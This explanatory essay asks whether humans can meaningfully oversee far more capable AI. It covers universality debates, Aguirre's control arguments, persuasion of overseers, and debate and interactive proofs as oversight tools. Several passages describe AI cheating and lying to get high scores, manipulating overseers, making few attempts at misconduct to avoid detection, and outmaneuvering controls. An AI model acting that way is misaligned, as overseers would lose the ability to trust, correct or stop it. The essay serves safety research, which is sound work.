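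In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn against building superhuman AI, illustrate a related difference with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the way from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, turn by turn, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way around a traffic jam and would do better at designing streets for another town.

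Like Alice, the payroll manager could follow her new program by hand, tracing the code for one nurse and arriving at the correct salary. But unless she understood the design, she would have to trace the code again to find out what happens to a nurse who changes contracts on the last day of February.

In the conversation that Walker hosted, Deutsch said that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language, but that somebody first has to create the necessary knowledge, so the power to compute is not enough. The theorem about Turing machines therefore shows only that people can carry out any computation, given enough time and paper. Deutsch makes a separate claim that people can understand everything, which he supports with a general view of explanation, not a proof.

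Limits of degree can also put an idea out of reach, most simply when a person runs out of time. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people cannot seem to learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game, and conclude that human intelligence "is not universal". They mean what brains can do alone, whereas Deutsch would let the player use a computer, so they disagree partly about what counts as a person's own ability.

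An AI's thought could also be beyond human understanding if one of the steps leading to it were too complex. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, proposes that an agent can get from one state of meaning to another only through a chain of steps, each within a fixed limit of complexity. A student can follow a 500-page proof if each line is simple. But if a single line requires her to hold 200 facts in mind at once, and nobody can break it into smaller ones, another year of study may not help. A difference of degree in memory would then have the same effect as a difference in kind.

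Li's account is speculative, and it derives the limit from the energy needed to erase information. By Li's formula, a 20-watt brain at body temperature could process about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, but people reach the limits of their working memory long before that. Universalists can also reply that people use abstraction to break up large steps, as when 200 facts about traders become one fact about a market. It is an open question whether this always works, since some facts might depend on so many details at once that any summary loses what matters.

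### Adding to the brain

Deutsch's remedy for all such limits is more hardware, and he quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A commenter replies that Einstein's important results went back into his head, where he could reason with them further. If a person gives a problem to a machine and cannot analyze the result, the understanding belongs at best to the person and the machine together. The philosopher John Searle made the point with a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions. The man does not know what the answers mean, even if they are excellent.

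Better hardware inside the brain would avoid this problem. The same commenter accepts that he could come to understand anything if someone slowly added components to his brain until he thought of them as parts of himself. But his future self could not explain it to him as he is now. This matters for oversight because the people who have to approve an AI's work next year will have today's brains. Patel also doubts that anyone could expand human speed and memory arbitrarily and easily, and until that is possible, augmentation does little to help.

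Another objection is that finite beings are never universal. A universal Turing machine has endless memory and accepts any program, while nobody can wipe a brain and reload it. Some of the brain's structure, such as an inborn framework for language, may be fixed and may rule out certain ideas. A defender of Deutsch answers that people don't need endless memory, only the ability to add more. That is a good answer to the shortage of memory, but it doesn't help with fixed structure, because a person who adds memory by filling notebooks still has to read them with the same brain.

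### Animals and the threshold

Animals are the best-known examples of minds that cannot follow our thinking, and biologists and psychologists disagree about what separates us from them. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disputed this in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that human bodies and brains evolved gradually from those of other animals, but argued that the minds differ profoundly. In their account, animals respond to similarities they can perceive, while only humans reason systematically about the roles things play. For example, a person can see that a password is to an account what a key is to a door, although a password looks nothing like a key.

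Human overseers have reason for concern whether the gap between them and an AI is one of degree or of kind. If Darwin was right, a difference in degree is enough to keep a chimpanzee from ever learning quantum theory, and a larger difference of the same sort might separate us from an AI. On the view of Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, fairly small changes in a brain can produce a difference in kind, and further changes might do so again.

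On animals, Deutsch sides with the second view. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto a door handle to open the door, as if it had formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program, which also works in places no cat has seen. A wolf can weave between unfamiliar trees after a rabbit, and another wolf in the same place would do the same thing. But no wolf can tell a story about the chase, and Deutsch considers storytelling a creative activity of the same kind as explaining.

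He also guesses that an ape's brain has room for a complete human mind, if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron, which weakens his own argument from hardware. If so, chimpanzees fail to understand quantum theory because of their program rather than their hardware. People could be in the same position relative to an AI. Their brains might be able to run the necessary program, but they couldn't acquire it through study.

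Universalists reply that people have passed a threshold that animals have not. An ant's nervous system may well be universal hardware too, but nobody can teach an ant to use it that way. People can learn to run any program by hand, and they also invented the theory of such programs. Universalists say that once a mind can build new concepts out of old ones without limit, it has no further threshold to cross. Computing offers a precedent, since several jumps in power separate simple devices from universal ones, but nobody has found a physical machine that can compute anything a universal one cannot.

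The precedent is encouraging, but mathematicians can state exactly what a Turing machine computes, and nobody has a comparable definition of understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares say that generality has no mature formal theory, but they think it comes in degrees. Deep Blue could not play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, built for the board game Go, also worked for chess and Atari video games, but could not be used to fetch milk from the store. People are far more general than these systems, and they are stronger learners than mice. None of this suggests that the series ends with people. A chimpanzee able to reason about this might have looked at an ant and wrongly concluded that chimpanzees were past the last threshold.

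The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its best-known form in 1989. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if the mind cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys may be able to understand things that rats cannot, and humans may be able to understand things that monkeys cannot. McGinn believed that humans are probably closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He insisted that this property is entirely natural and seems mysterious only because of the kind of mind we have.

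This answers Deutsch's charge that believing in such limits is an appeal to the supernatural, but it doesn't establish that the limits exist. McGinn's main example is a problem that people have so far failed to solve, and people also failed for thousands of years to explain heredity. We can't tell from such failures whether a problem is beyond human understanding or only very hard.

### If ants were in charge

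In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes a difference in kind and explores the consequences. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans. He assumes that the humans want to follow the ants' wishes. He also rules out any change to the ants' minds, including augmentation.

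In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease kills the ants, the humans do not know what to do, because they never studied anything beyond their tasks. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and have learned to enjoy killing anteaters near a colony. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what a farm is.

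Later memoirs add safeguards, each with a drawback. Humans allowed only to give information can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection to them. Humans allowed only to take actions that ants would recognize can lead an infected ant away from the others, but cannot use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond an ant's understanding, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, including whether they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since an ant that understood it would no longer be much like an ant.

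The story illustrates how a difference in kind would affect a rule that sounds sensible, that an AI may only do what its overseers understand. The rule would prevent the anteater farms, but also the cure. The story does not show that AI will be to us as we are to ants, and Conitzer does not claim that it does. Unlike an ant, a human overseer can ask an AI what a farm is, ask again if the answer makes no sense, and spend a year on the subject. Universalists would say that this ability to ask and learn is exactly the threshold they mean.

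Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will not get much further than a talented person could after a lifetime of study. He finds it implausible that humans are already near a maximum, given how recently they appeared. He is more sympathetic to the idea that language, culture and some help from AI could keep extending what people grasp, but sees no reason to be confident that this would bring everything important within reach. As a hint that it might not, he mentions quantum physics, which people still do not understand intuitively a century after its discovery. The hint is weak, because physicists can calculate with quantum theory, build devices with it and notice when someone gets it wrong, which is far more than the kindergartner could do with his symbols.

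### Concepts that people may lack

Language models offer a more direct way to look for alien thoughts, because researchers can examine their internal activity. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these *xeno-representations* and separate them from ideas that people simply had not thought of. A recent proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro is an example of the latter. It settled a question that Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966, and avoided a move that mathematicians had made in all work on the subject since 1935. The proof surprised a mathematician who had worked on the problem for many years, but he could follow it.

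Pierucci and colleagues begin with a mathematical argument. A *property* of a model's internal state is any set of possible states, such as all those in which the model is representing Paris. A description is a finite string of symbols. If the state can vary continuously, there are more properties than finite descriptions, in the same sense that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Some properties therefore have no description.

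The argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to the temperature in a thermostat, which can also vary continuously, and nobody thinks a thermostat has thoughts that humans can't understand. Pierucci and colleagues themselves point out that most of these properties are arbitrary sets that a model doesn't use. They add that real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has finitely many states. With N states there are 2^N properties, and each has a finite description, if only as a list. The lists can be impossibly long, and there can be far too many to write. A component with just 300 states has about 2 × 10^90 properties, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In real models, then, the gap between properties and descriptions is one of degree, though nobody could close it by writing lists.

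Whether trained models use distinctions that people cannot express is an empirical question. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for internal structures with three features: researchers can find the structure reliably across many inputs, changing it changes what the model does, and attempts to say what it means keep failing or giving different answers. Researchers can already find and change the structures for some familiar concepts. For example, they have found a pattern in one model's activity that is associated with refusing requests. When they remove it, the model refuses much less often, and when they add it, the model refuses more. Researchers could control a xeno-representation in the same way, but they could not say what it means.

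So far, researchers have mostly found concepts in AI models that humans already had. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the search methods. Many methods start from examples that people have labeled "true" and "false", or "polite" and "rude", and can only find what the labels describe. Models also learn mainly from human writing, so they probably share many human concepts. The failure to find many alien concepts is therefore weak evidence that models lack them.

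Even a structure with all three features would show only that people lack a concept now. Nobody had the concept of a virus in 1850, and schoolchildren learn it today. To find out whether people can understand a concept, researchers have to try to teach it to them, as they have already done with chess grandmasters and concepts from the program AlphaZero.

Suppose a model sorts chemical compounds into two groups by a distinction that nobody can name. Volunteers study thousands of sorted examples and then sort new ones. They can use any notes and tools except the model itself, which would give them every answer without their understanding anything. By guessing, they would get 50% right. If they reach 60% after ten hours and 75% after a hundred, the gap looks like one of degree. If the most capable and motivated volunteers are still at 50% after several years, that is evidence of a difference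 in kind.

Deutsch could still say that the volunteers lacked some background knowledge or needed more memory. Researchers could make this reply harder to defend by giving the same lessons to an AI that is slower than the volunteers and has less memory. If the AI learned the distinction and the volunteers did not, speed and memory could not be the reason. Even if people repeatedly learned what a model knows, that would not prove universality either, because the lessons could only cover concepts that somebody had found.

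## Why might a large intelligence gap make oversight meaningless?

Whether the gap is one of degree or of kind, it takes a further argument to show that people could not oversee an AI across it. Some pessimists state only the conclusion. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), for instance, asserts that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Others give steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and finds one such chain among four speakers: AI soon surpasses people, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit them, and they can therefore neither control it nor negotiate with it. Applied to oversight, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

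1. Overseeing a system requires judging its work.
2. Judging the work requires an ability comparable to the one that produced it.
3. Across a large intelligence gap, the overseer lacks a comparable ability.
4. Therefore, across a large gap, oversight exists only on paper.

Premise 1 follows from the meaning of oversight, and premise 3 from what people mean by a large gap. **Premise 2 is the one in dispute.**

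Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of governors and governed. Citizens need this parity to follow a government's reasons, recognize arbitrary interference, and assess the government's record. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements, such as accountability and the possibility of correction, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might repair two of these failures, but Rost sees no institutional remedy for the other two. Citizens could not understand the authority's reasons, and they could not effectively contest its decisions, which would leave them dominated even if it treated them well. Rost also finds that safeguards which normally work independently begin to fail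 together, because they all depend on the same ability to judge.

Premise 2 has many everyday counterexamples. A diner who cannot cook can tell that the chicken is raw, and someone who knows no meteorology can compare a week of forecasts with the actual weather. As Rost explains, the philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority can be legitimate even if people do not understand its reasoning, as long as they can independently assess how well it performs. People can check a weather forecast within a day, but those who order a bridge meant to last a hundred years will probably not live to see whether it does. A system's good record is also weak evidence about a more capable successor. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly has warned that people who can prevent a critical incident today cannot assume that they will keep control of more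 capable systems.

So premise 2 is false as a general rule, but it may hold for work whose faults appear late or only to an expert. People can also intervene in a system whose work they cannot judge in detail. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes comprehension, which is understanding how a system works and what it will do, from control, which is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension has failed. The payroll manager who cannot follow her new code can still go back to last month's program if she notices that something is wrong. Noticing this takes some ability, but less than judging the code. A pessimist therefore has to explain why even this modest judgment would fail.

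### The executive who lives too slowly

Anthony Aguirre tries to do so in *Control Inversion* (2025). He writes about control, which Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that people often confuse with oversight. Aguirre's "meaningful human control" includes the power to correct and stop a system, however, so his argument applies to oversight as well. He requires five things:

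- *Comprehensibility*: people can understand what the system is doing.
- *Goal modification*: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- *Behavioral boundaries*: they can set limits that it keeps to.
- *Decision override*: they can overrule a particular decision.
- *Emergency shutdown*: they can switch it off.

Except for comprehensibility, these are all powers to act, and a person could have them without understanding the system at all. But she would not know when to use them, just as a passenger can have a working emergency brake without knowing whether the train is on the right track.

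Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not have this kind of control over a superintelligence. First, control is adversarial. It puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he expects whatever constraints they start with to fail. Second, he believes people and a superintelligence would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless, even if the system were perfectly *aligned*, meaning that it wanted what people want. Third, he argues that companies build AI in circumstances that undermine strong control measures: competition, economic pressure to delegate, and the possibility that AI systems spread on their own.

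He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at 1/50 of the rate of her rapidly growing company, so a company year lasts about a week for her. More than a working week passes in the company while she spends an hour reading a report, and ten pass while she sleeps for eight hours. If 200 decisions deserve her attention each company day, the company has to make 10,000 of them during one of her days. If she can deal with 50, she sees one in 200.

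The head of the company could lose control even if all her staff were loyal. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in *Import AI 435*, describes how they find well-meaning ways to work around her so that the company can run in real time. They might ask her for general policies instead of individual decisions, then interpret those policies themselves in new cases. They might also prepare the remaining decisions so thoroughly that she only has to sign. Control is impossible when her orders arrive too late to matter, and it becomes meaningless if she approves whatever she receives. An aligned AI system could leave its overseers with nothing to do in the same way.

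The executive is as intelligent as her employees and differs from them only in speed. She loses control because the company cannot wait for her, which requires neither a difference in kind nor employees who are better at their jobs. If she could make the company pause before every important decision, she would keep control, but the company would be very slow, and Aguirre argues that a competing company would not pause.

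*What Success Might Look Like* describes a more hopeful scenario, in which Alice owns a company run by an AI called SuperMind in an economy full of other superintelligences. She cannot understand the details of what her company does, yet she is meaningfully in control of it. The story shows that this kind of control is compatible with not understanding the details. It is not evidence that people can reach this situation, because it deliberately leaves open how they would do so.

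Aguirre makes an exception of his own. He thinks that people might be able to control a superintelligence made of formally verified systems, if developers built it with extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. He adds that this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that a human can always shut it down. Aguirre wrote in an earlier essay that this is possible now for quite short programs and simple properties, and that AI-powered proof software might extend it to much more complex programs. (Undecidability results rule out a method that works for every program, but developers can choose programs that they are able to verify.)

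The exception weakens premise 2. A simple program can check a proof line by line, even when finding the proof took great ingenuity. The overseer can therefore be far less capable than the system that found the proof, as long as she knows that the proven property is the one she cares about.

### Speed, volume and complexity

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes superintelligent systems that operate hundreds of times faster than people, take in vastly more data, hold enormous amounts in mind at once, and form larger and more effective groups. These are all differences in degree. The AI researcher Paul Christiano believes there could soon be billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything and think much faster (Christiano's 2026 lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If a billion agents each produced one page a day and a person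 could check 200 pages a day, checking them all would take five million people.

Complexity adds to a reviewer's work because the parts of a system affect one another. A program with 10 modules has 45 pairs of modules that might interact, and one with 100 modules has 4,950. A reviewer who wants to rule out harmful interactions therefore has 110 times as many pairs to check in a program that is ten times as long. This is still a difference in degree, and it would become a difference in kind only if nobody could break the system into parts that a person can understand.

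According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people can intervene only if they have the information to notice that something is wrong, the time to react, and a practical means of stopping it. They lose the time when a system acts too fast, and the information when it is too complex to follow. They can also lose the means of stopping it, when an organization has the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going without it. For example, a hospital that switches off its payroll software still has to pay 6,000 people on Friday. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that kill switches and rollbacks may help little once an agent has done something irreversible.

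Experiments take time however fast an AI thinks. Deutsch made this point against runaway improvement, and it is also the best reply to the argument from speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) applies it to technology in general and predicts that major breakthroughs will take months or years, in an "explosion in slow motion". If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, overseers have five years to watch it, however quickly an AI designed the drug. The paper accepts that this does not help in purely digital settings, such as financial transfers at machine speed. There it recommends adding a physical step, such as a key that somebody has to turn, or requiring several people to authorize the action. The payroll manager's hospital could require this for the final transfer of the money, but the people authorizing it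 would still need some way to tell whether the amounts are right.

People also do not have to approve everything themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures as ways to lighten the burden on supervisors. The newsletter Understanding AI expects AI to take over tactical decisions while people keep the strategic ones. A Waymo taxi already makes its own second-to-second driving decisions, and in war a general could still decide which part of the battlefield a drone should fly to. One reader objected that this assumes a limit that AI will not cross. If AI also became better at strategy, people could still insist on making the strategic decisions, but they would make worse ones, and anyone in a competition would be tempted to hand them to AI.

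AI systems could also do the monitoring. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, hopes that aligned AI systems can stay ahead of misaligned ones and help people keep control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this would require capping the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI-run companies to operate much faster than human-run ones and calls all the proposals for keeping humans in control flawed, including his own.

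### Plans whose steps nobody can foresee

Vernor Vinge held that people cannot see past the arrival of minds greater than their own. He compared this limit to an opaque wall, which science-fiction writers had been among the first to run into. A novelist can call her character a genius, but she cannot give him an idea that she could not have had herself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to make the point more precise. If a club player could predict every move of a much stronger program, she could play as well as the program by making those moves. Since she can't play that well, she can't predict every move. But she can predict that the program will win. The stronger the program is, the less she can predict its moves and the more certain she can be that it will win, as long as she knows its goal.

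*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who fear an uncontrolled superintelligence think it impossible to say exactly what would happen, yet tend to predict that humanity would not survive. These views are compatible because the prediction comes from what they take to be the system's likely goals, not from any particular plan. If they are wrong about the goals, the prediction fails.

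A small difference in degree is enough to make a system unpredictable in this sense, because a weaker player fails to foresee some moves of any consistently better player. An overseer can't approve a plan step by step if she doesn't see where the steps lead. Similarly, a hiker following a mountain guide through fog can't predict the next turn, but she expects to arrive at the hut because she knows the guide wants to get there. The turns would look the same to her if he wanted to go somewhere else.

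Judging a plan is often easier than predicting it. After the chess program has moved, the club player can ask for an explanation, try out the replies, and sometimes see why the move is good. The hiker can insist on stopping at every marked point on the map, and turn back if one doesn't appear. An overseer can also limit the possible results without foreseeing the choices. For example, a chess program will only move chess pieces, even though nobody can predict its moves.

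Vinge doubted that such limits would last. In a passage that the Museum of Synthetic Voices quotes, he argued that any rules strict enough to be effective would produce a machine clearly less able than the unconstrained versions. This argument implies that people in a competition may not choose the limited machine, but the limits could still work for those who did.

### Persuasion of the overseer

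An overseer with enough time and information could still make the wrong decision because the system persuaded her to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it has superhuman general intelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him alongside Yudkowsky, who suspects that a superintelligence could be extremely persuasive because people do not understand exactly how their own brains work.

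Swindlers regularly deceive people who are cleverer than they are, so persuasion does not require a difference in kind or even a general intelligence gap. A difference in kind might even offer some protection. A dog cannot be persuaded by arguments because it cannot follow them, although its owner can still lure it with food. A human overseer can follow arguments well enough to be persuaded by them but may still miss the mistake.

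The main reply is that the system would usually have to persuade more than one person. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that even if a superintelligence could manipulate people into giving it control, a decisive transfer of control would still depend on institutional and technical chokepoints. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of persuading any one official to approve something harmful. If five officials must all agree, and each decides independently, the chance falls to about one in 400. But if the same argument works on all of them or on none, the chance stays at 30%. The protection therefore depends on how differently the officials think. It also depends on how persuasive AI systems are in practice, which experiments would have to measure.

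### Active opposition

Even an honest system could cause the difficulties described so far, including some of those with persuasion, because it may sincerely believe a bad argument. Each difficulty gets worse if the system works against its overseers, which can happen even if nobody designed it to be hostile. Christiano says that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

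The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI could defeat any combination of people opposing it without being vastly more intelligent, as long as its decisions were slightly and consistently better than theirs. Its main example is a team video game in which a lead of 1,500 rating points gives a player's team odds of about 3 to 1. Eight such steps separate an average player from the best, and if the odds triple with each step, they reach 6,561 to 1.

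A small difference in degree can also become decisive if a contest is repeated enough times. A player who wins 55% of rounds has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws a similar lesson from history, in which a strategic edge has often made formal checks and balances irrelevant in practice.

In oversight, unlike in a game, the two sides may need different things to win. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at serious misconduct and its overseer has a 5% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. If noticing one attempt is enough to let her shut the system down, she has a 99.4% chance of being able to do so. If instead she notices 99% of attempts, but a single missed one does irreversible harm, her chance of catching all 100 is only 37%. She is therefore better off with a 5% detection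 rate when mistakes are recoverable than with a 99% rate when they are not. The first calculation is optimistic, however, because a capable system would have reason to make very few attempts.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and AI systems may lack all of these. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. She also argues that AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI system that makes art by itself would be far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 who uses an AI art program. Her argument is strongest for systems that are only somewhat better than people, and she does not claim that it removes the danger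 from much more capable ones.

### Are there ceilings on intelligence?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people may lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). A lead that large is impossible in some fields. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no player can be 1,000 times better than a careful child.

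In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts describe two reasons a task can leave little room to outperform humans. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do it well. Their main examples of the hard kind are chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

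Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. To see ten days further ahead, a forecaster needs measurements 32 times as precise, and to see thirty days further, about 33,000 times as precise. Greater intelligence could improve her instruments and her model, but it could not make her measurements perfect, because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Heninger and Johnson conclude that even an unlimited mind could not make most long-range predictions about a chaotic system, though it could often still predict the system's statistics.

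Heninger and Johnson think the human brain is probably chaotic enough to make some important aspects of behavior unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person, though they present this as a possibility. One commenter replied that people manipulate one another all the time without being able to predict exactly what the other person will do. Another still found the idea somewhat comforting, because if a system had to keep adjusting its influence, a person could recover by getting away from it for a while.

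Ceilings on performance help an overseer in two ways. If people are already close to perfect at a task, the gap is small and the overseer can judge the work. If nobody can do the task well, the overseer can reject claims of success, such as a confident forecast of the weather on a particular afternoon next summer. Many of the tasks that matter for oversight lie between these extremes. Grace expects a lot of room above human performance in competitive tasks, in tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck, and in tasks for which people use very inefficient methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. Programming and strategy fit at least one of these descriptions. She guesses that there is a lot of room overall, though she does not find this obvious.

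The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that Heninger and Johnson had conflated two questions. He agreed that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but argued that it could still far surpass humans. He imagined an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do working together at 100 times human speed. It would do about 125,000 times as much thinking as all of humanity in the same period. It could not forecast next summer's weather, and none of its simulated people would need to have a thought beyond a smart human's reach. Even so, an unaided overseer could not keep up with it.

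Other commenters pointed out that unpredictable things can still be manageable. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but they can build houses that withstand it. An expert pinball player keeps the ball away from areas where its motion is too chaotic to control. A superintelligence could similarly manage people without predicting their behavior, so chaos may restrict its power less than Heninger and Johnson suggest.

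Overseers can use the same approach. One commenter argued that a controller with a fast feedback loop can cancel out the influence of a much more intelligent agent, unless that agent disables it. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees even if a brilliant physicist keeps opening the window. It responds to the temperature without having to model what she is doing, but it can't keep the room warm if she switches off the heating.

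## What can a weak checker prove about a much stronger system?

The pessimists' argument depends on the premise that judging work takes an ability comparable to producing it. There are exceptions, since a diner who cannot cook can still recognize raw chicken. Computer scientists have studied how far such exceptions extend since the 1980s. In their usual setup, a weak checker questions a far more powerful system that may lie, and they try to prove which claims the checker can still verify.

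### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose a student has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. If she tries the prime numbers in order, she fails with 22 of them before 83 works. Her teacher can check her answer by multiplying 83 by 97. A more talented student might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The teacher can check this student's answer the same way, without having thought of the method. The difference in difficulty between finding and checking is far greater for a 600-digit number. If its factors are large primes, ordinary computers have no known practical way to find them, but they can multiply them in a fraction of a second.

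The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows like n² or n³, rather than 2^n, where n is the size of the problem. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compare the two classes to two levels of supervision. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling a photo. Other tasks, such as steering a robot through a backflip, are too hard for them to demonstrate, but they can judge whether the robot did well.

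Some claims are easier to check than others. A system can prove that a payroll program has a fault by pointing to one wrong salary, but a single correct salary doesn't prove that the program has no faults. Overseers mostly want to know that nothing is wrong, and many claims of that kind have no known short proof.

### Testing an ability that the checker lacks

A checker can sometimes verify more by asking questions than by reading a finished answer. The woman who cannot tell red from green did this when she tested her friend's claim about the two balls. She can toss a coin where he can't see it and swap the balls only if it lands heads, so that he can't guess her pattern.

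If the balls are identical, he sees the same thing whether or not she swapped them, so he has a 50% chance of being right in each round. A false claim therefore has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of surviving twenty rounds. Greater intelligence would not improve his odds, because he has no information about whether she swapped the balls unless he cheats by peeking at the coin.

The test shows her only that he can tell the balls apart, not that one is red and the other green. He could have passed by spotting a tiny scratch on one of them. The test also can't reveal whether he is hiding an ability. If he wanted her to believe that the balls were identical, he could guess.

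Even so, she has verified a claim about an ability she lacks entirely. A checker therefore does not always need comparable ability, even when the gap is one of kind. She needed a consequence of the claim that she could check herself, in this case whether she had swapped the balls.

### Proofs by questioning

The test with the balls is a simple *interactive proof*. In such a proof, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier*, who can toss coins, that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince her of a true claim, but she rejects a false one with high probability, whatever the prover does.

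In 1992 Adi Shamir published a theorem, written IP = PSPACE, that identifies which problems this method can check. IP is the class of problems whose answers a fast verifier can check by questioning a prover of unlimited power. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. The theorem states that the two classes are the same. For example, a verifier who could never work out whether the first player can force a win in a move-limited game of Go could still check a prover's answer.

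The method relies on polynomials, expressions such as x³ + 2x. The verifier has the prover restate its claim in terms of polynomials, then tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points, so if she picks one of a million points at random, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the true one there. She can't calculate the true value herself at first, but each answer leads to a simpler claim, until she reaches one she can check herself.

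Shamir's theorem applies only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions and the meaning depends on human judgment. A computation that relies on a person to judge whether a clause is clear is using a *black box*, something that gives answers but has no formula anyone can inspect. The theorem does not hold in general for computations that can consult a black box.

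### Debate between two systems

Irving and colleagues proposed adding a second AI. In *debate*, the two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems to win.

For example, someone asks where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to a point she can settle, without seeing a full list of each place's advantages. If both systems choose their best moves, this line is evidence about all the others.

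The method could work similarly for software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one system writes a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives a wrong result, and the writer defends it by tracing each step. The reviewer then attacks a step that uses a standard library, the writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that a different version is installed. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program, so the payroll manager could settle a dispute like this well before Friday.

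Irving and colleagues proved that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. Without any statements, the judge can answer only the questions in P. One statement from one system lets her also answer those in NP, and each further statement may let her answer still more.

Suppose two systems debate how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000, and a human judges. The correct answer is 168, but one system says 169. To defend this, it has to divide the total, and it claims that there are 95 primes up to 500 and 74 above. The true number above 500 is 73, so its opponent challenges the upper half. The first system then has to divide that half, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about one number, perhaps 713, which the first system has counted as prime. The judge divides 713 by 23 and gets 31, so 713 is not prime. She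 has only had to add some small numbers and check one larger one. For the primes up to 2^200, she would need about 200 rounds. Counting them with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^100 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

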